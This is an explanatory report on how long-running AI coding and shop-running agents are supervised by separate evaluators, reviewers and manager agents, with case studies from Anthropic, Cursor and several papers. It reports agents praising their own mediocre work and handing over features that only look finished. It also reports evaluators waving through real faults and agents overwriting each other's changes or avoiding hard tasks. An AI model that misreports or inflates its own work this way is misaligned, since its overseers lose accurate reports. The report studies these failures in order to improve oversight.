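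Models do less well on tasks where no program can check the answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument is similar to reviewing work, so a model that can build software for longer isn't necessarily a better judge of it.

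### A builder and a separate evaluator

An Anthropic engineer, writing about harnesses in March 2026, noticed that agents praised their own work even when a person could see it was mediocre. A separate evaluator was also lenient, since it too was a language model, but the engineer found it much easier to make the evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work.

The resulting harness has three agents, a planner, a builder and an evaluator, which work as follows:

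1. The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. It describes the product but leaves most technical details to the builder, because a technical mistake in the specification would spread through the code.
2. The builder and the evaluator agree in writing on what will count as "done" for the next feature, and on how to test it.
3. The builder writes the feature, assesses it and hands it over.
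4. The evaluator clicks through the running application in a browser and tests the interface, the server and the database. It grades the product's depth, functionality, visual design and code quality.
5. If any grade is below its threshold, the feature fails and the builder receives a detailed list of faults.

The agreements were detailed, with 27 criteria for a level editor in one stage of a project. Setting the criteria before the code exists makes it harder for the builder to redefine success to fit what it has built.

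*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) takes this idea further in a case study of one large change, which affected 189 files in a program of 717,000 lines. No tests could establish whether the change worked, and no person reviewed the code. Instead, a new session of the same agent compared the code with a specification finalized before the code was written. The paper attributes the check's independence to the specification rather than to the reviewer. Using a fixed specification helps keep the reviewer from accepting the builder's excuses, but it doesn't protect against mistakes in the specification itself.

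The engineer tested the harness by giving it and a single agent the same one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games. The harness cost more than 20 times as much. The single agent's program looked right at first, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The harness planned 16 features over ten stages and produced a game the engineer could play, though a character overlapped with a platform after landing on it and a high wall blocked the way.

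The comparison used one run of each system, and the person who built the harness judged both. The harness also had a planner, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the evaluator. The two systems didn't use equal compute either. For the price of one harness run, the engineer could have run the single agent 20 times and kept a version that worked.

The logs are better evidence that the evaluator helps, because they record specific bugs that it found by using the program. They can't show whether the builder would have found those bugs itself with more time.

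The evaluator also needed a lot of help. In early runs it found real faults but dismissed them as minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. The engineer had to read its logs, look for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrite its instructions several times before its grades were reasonable. Even then, some bugs in deeply nested features got through. Part of the judgment that the harness seems to automate therefore came from a person, and a different kind of product would probably require similar work.

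An experiment with web page design shows how hard it is to separate the effect of feedback from the effect of better instructions. The engineer wrote four criteria (overall design, originality, craft and functionality) and gave them to both the builder and the evaluator. Over 5 to 15 rounds, lasting up to four hours, the evaluator's scores generally rose and then levelled off. But the builder's first page, made before any feedback, was already noticeably better than a page made without the criteria. Huang and colleagues found something similar when they improved Self-Refine's first prompt.

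The engineer also often preferred a middle version to the last one, so a harness that keeps only the latest version can lose better work. But stopping early can miss a better version. In one run, a museum's website was polished but predictable by the ninth version, and the tenth replaced it with a three-dimensional gallery that visitors could walk through.

For a later test, the engineer switched from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, stopped dividing the work into stages and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. The engineer asked for a music production program that runs in a browser. The run took about four hours and cost $124, and the builder worked for more than two of those hours without losing coherence.

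The evaluator still found large gaps. In its first review, it reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels. In its second, it reported that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. These are false successes, since the builder had handed over features that only looked finished. The final program could produce a short song, but the evaluator couldn't hear it, so its feedback was of little use for judging the music. The engineer reports no comparison run without the evaluator.

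### Hundreds of agents on one program

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has tried supervision on a much larger scale. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, by Cursor's Lin (January 2026), describes a first attempt without a supervisor. The agents had equal status and chose their own tasks from a shared file. To stop two agents from taking the same task, each had to lock the file before changing it.

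Agents held locks for too long or forgot to release them, and twenty agents got through only as much work as two or three. A version without locks was more robust, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and the work went on for long periods without progress.

Cursor then divided the roles. Planners explore the code and create tasks, and can start other planners for particular areas. Each worker completes its task without coordinating with the others. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decides whether the project should continue, and the next cycle starts fresh. This separates management from supervision, although the judge makes only one decision and Lin doesn't report how often it was right.

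The system ran for almost a week and wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser. In July, Lin described the result as a proof of concept that was far from polished software. In another project, the agents spent more than three weeks moving Cursor's own code to a different framework. The new code passed early automated checks but still needed careful review.

At first, Cursor also had an integrator, an agent that controlled quality and resolved conflicts between changes. It slowed the project more than it helped, so Cursor removed it and let the workers resolve their own conflicts. By July this no longer worked. The browser project had peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved changes) per hour, while the new system peaked at about 1,000 per second. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin reports that workers facing a conflict tended to overwrite the other agent's change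 or abandon their own, so Cursor added a neutral agent to settle conflicts.

The July system also has several reviewers. Some receive the worker's full transcript, some only its output and some only the code. Cursor tried running reviewers on other models too. No reviewer caught everything, but Lin found that reviewers with different blind spots worked well together and suspects they contributed a lot to the quality of the results.

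The idea is sound if the reviewers' errors are independent enough, but Lin does not report how many faults each reviewer found, how many all of them missed, or how often they rejected good work.

### Rebuilding SQLite

Cursor tested the old and new systems on the same project, with the same models and time budget. The agents had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database engine, in the programming language Rust. They had its 835-page manual but no access to the internet or to the original program, its code or its tests.

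The score was the share of queries that the new engine answered correctly in a test suite of millions. The agents didn't know the suite existed, and people checked the finished code for cheating. This is a much stronger standard than the builder's opinion of an application.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries answered correctly by the four-hour limit, four model combinations | 11–77% | 73–85% |
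| Commits in the first two hours, with Grok 4.5 | 68,000 | about 1,000 |
| Conflicts between changes, with Grok 4.5 | more than 70,000 | fewer than 1,000 |
| Lines of engine code, with Fable 5 as planner | 64,305 | 9,908 |

The new system did better with every combination of models, and all four of its versions eventually passed the full suite. Costs ranged from $1,339, with Opus 4.8 as planner and the cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker, to $10,565, with GPT-5.5 in both roles. Workers accounted for most of the difference, costing $411 in the first case and $9,373 in the second.

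The experiment is good evidence that the new system as a whole is better than the old one, but it doesn't isolate the effect of review. Besides the reviewers, Cursor had added a new version control system, shared design documents, the neutral agent for conflicts, a way to split oversized files and a guide that the agents write for one another. Lin reports no run of the new system without reviewers. The published costs are split between planners and workers, so they don't show how much review cost.

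The old system's worst failure seems to have been one of coordination. With Grok 4.5, conflicts kept accelerating until Cursor paused the run before the two-hour mark, and one file had 7,771 of them. Better reviews of each agent's work would not have stopped agents from overwriting one another. With Fable 5 as planner, even the old system eventually passed every test, so the new system's main benefits in that case were speed and a program less than a sixth as long.

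### A manager for a shopkeeper

A shop is harder to supervise than a software project, where tests can reveal a bad decision within minutes. In a shop, a generous discount may please a customer and still lose money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small office shop run by Claudius, an agent based on Anthropic's model Claude. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, partly because customers talked it into discounts and free items. For the second phase, Anthropic added a manager agent, Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and whose approval Claudius needed for financial decisions.

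After the manager was added, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But the manager approved about eight of every nine requests for lenient treatment of customers. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so judging by discounts alone would have made the manager look more successful than it was. Refunds and credits give up the whole price of an item rather than the part a discount gives up.

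The shop also began to make money, though Anthropic suspects this was despite the manager. Claudius now ran on newer models, had better tools and could always see what it had paid for its stock, and the staff had begun to tire of asking for deals. Anthropic didn't run a shop with the same improvements but no manager, so we can't tell from the profit what the manager contributed.

The manager and the shopkeeper used the same underlying model, and Anthropic found that they shared many weaknesses. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead. Another employee had to point out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The two agents also sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic changed their prompts.

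A fixed procedure worked better than the manager. Before answering a request for a new product, Claudius had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools. Its prices and delivery times went up but became more realistic. The procedure gave Claudius outside information, whereas the manager mostly added another opinion from the same model. A third agent, which designed and sold merchandise, also helped, probably because it had a separate job.

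Before their experiment, Park and Choi observed another case of this kind in a loop running on a real website. After the loop had approved every cycle it assessed, the developers based the verdict on real outcomes. Each rejection then left a note that the next session had to read first. Park and Choi report that the loop's behaviour reversed, but this was a single deployment of 61 cycles with no comparison.

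### A controlled test of the tester's findings

The best controlled evidence about review on long software tasks comes from *Harness-of-Harness* (Yan, Su and colleagues, 2026). Its system runs an existing coding agent in a repeating cycle of three roles. A planner chooses a small piece of work, a developer builds it, and a tester checks the result against the plan and the original requirements. In each cycle, the planner must add something new as well as fix problems, so that the project doesn't turn into endless repairs.

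All three roles use the same model, but the software around them keeps them separate by controlling what each can read and change. The planner can't edit the program, and the tester examines a fixed version instead of relying on the developer's claim that the work is finished. The tester's findings then go to the next planner, along with a list of working behaviour that must be preserved.

Yan and colleagues tested three combinations of coding agent and model, including Codex with GPT-5.5, on three benchmarks. After three cycles, the system scored higher than the same coding agents without it:

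| Benchmark | Gain in points |
| --- | --- |
| GameCraft-Bench (building games) | 16.6–22.1 |
| FrontierSWE (hard software projects) | 19–29 |
| ProgramBench (building programs from scratch) | 6.1–16.9 |

These gains may not come from review alone, because three cycles call the underlying agent nine times and include planning as well as testing. On FrontierSWE, the score with GPT-5.5 rose from 22% to about 73% over ten cycles. This shows that the agent can keep improving a project for a long time, but not whether the improvement comes from the reviews or the additional work.

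The more useful result is an ablation on 45 game-building tasks. The full system scored 71.5, and a version without "evidence feedback" scored 65.2. The evidence is what the tester established about the program, so the 6.3-point difference estimates how much that information helps later cycles. If the ablation used one of the combinations from the main test, this is roughly a third of the gain on that benchmark. The rest would come from other parts of the system, such as planning and repeated work.

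With only 45 tasks, the estimate is uncertain. If the difference varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, its standard error would be about 3 points, and the true gain could be from almost nothing to about 12 points. The ablation also doesn't show whether a tester on a different model would have found more.

Yan and colleagues also ran the system for several days and more than 70 cycles, and it built a playable first-person shooter. For this project, they gave the agents extra tools and let them return to earlier versions after a serious setback. They did not do a comparison run, so the game, like the company case reports, is evidence only of what is possible.

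### How better models change the value of review

After the Anthropic engineer moved from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the builder could do some parts of an application by itself that had previously needed the evaluator. Checking those parts only added time and cost. The evaluator still found important faults in harder parts. The engineer concludes that an evaluator is worth using when a task is beyond what the model can do reliably alone.

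A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a builder succeeds with probability *p*, a review leads to the repair of a share *r* of the failures, a failure that nobody repairs costs *L*, and the review costs *k*. If the review never damages good work, it pays for itself when

(1 − *p*) × *r* × *L* > *k*

With invented values of *r* = 0.5, *L* = $1,000 and *k* = $50, the review is worthwhile if the builder succeeds less than 90% of the time. For a task at the model's time horizon, *p* is 0.5 and the review saves $250 on average. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will be about ten times longer in a year. At a constant error rate, a new model would then complete the same task about 93% of the time, and the review would save only about $33, less than its $50 cost.

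But developers also give better models longer tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, so developers who always assign tasks of that length will always have errors to catch, however long the horizon becomes. Those errors may also do more damage on longer tasks, because more work depends on each of them.

Ordinary office work still needs review, even when the strongest models do it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

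Developers can't easily tell in advance which checks a new model makes redundant. The Anthropic engineer first removed many parts of the harness together, got worse results and couldn't tell which part had mattered. Removing one part at a time showed that the division into stages was unnecessary with Opus 4.6, but that the builder attempted too little without the planner. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that makes such changes easier by storing the full record of a run outside both the harness and the model's context window. A developer can replace the harness without losing the record, and the new harness can look up steps that a summary left out.

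A newer model can also need more supervision than an older one. Cursor had planned to use GPT-5.6 Sol for the SQLite project, but it went into runaway spirals that Lin had not seen with any other model. It seemed more sensitive to literal and emphatic wording in the prompts. Cursor used GPT-5.5 instead because time was short and rewriting the prompts for one model would have made the comparison unfair.
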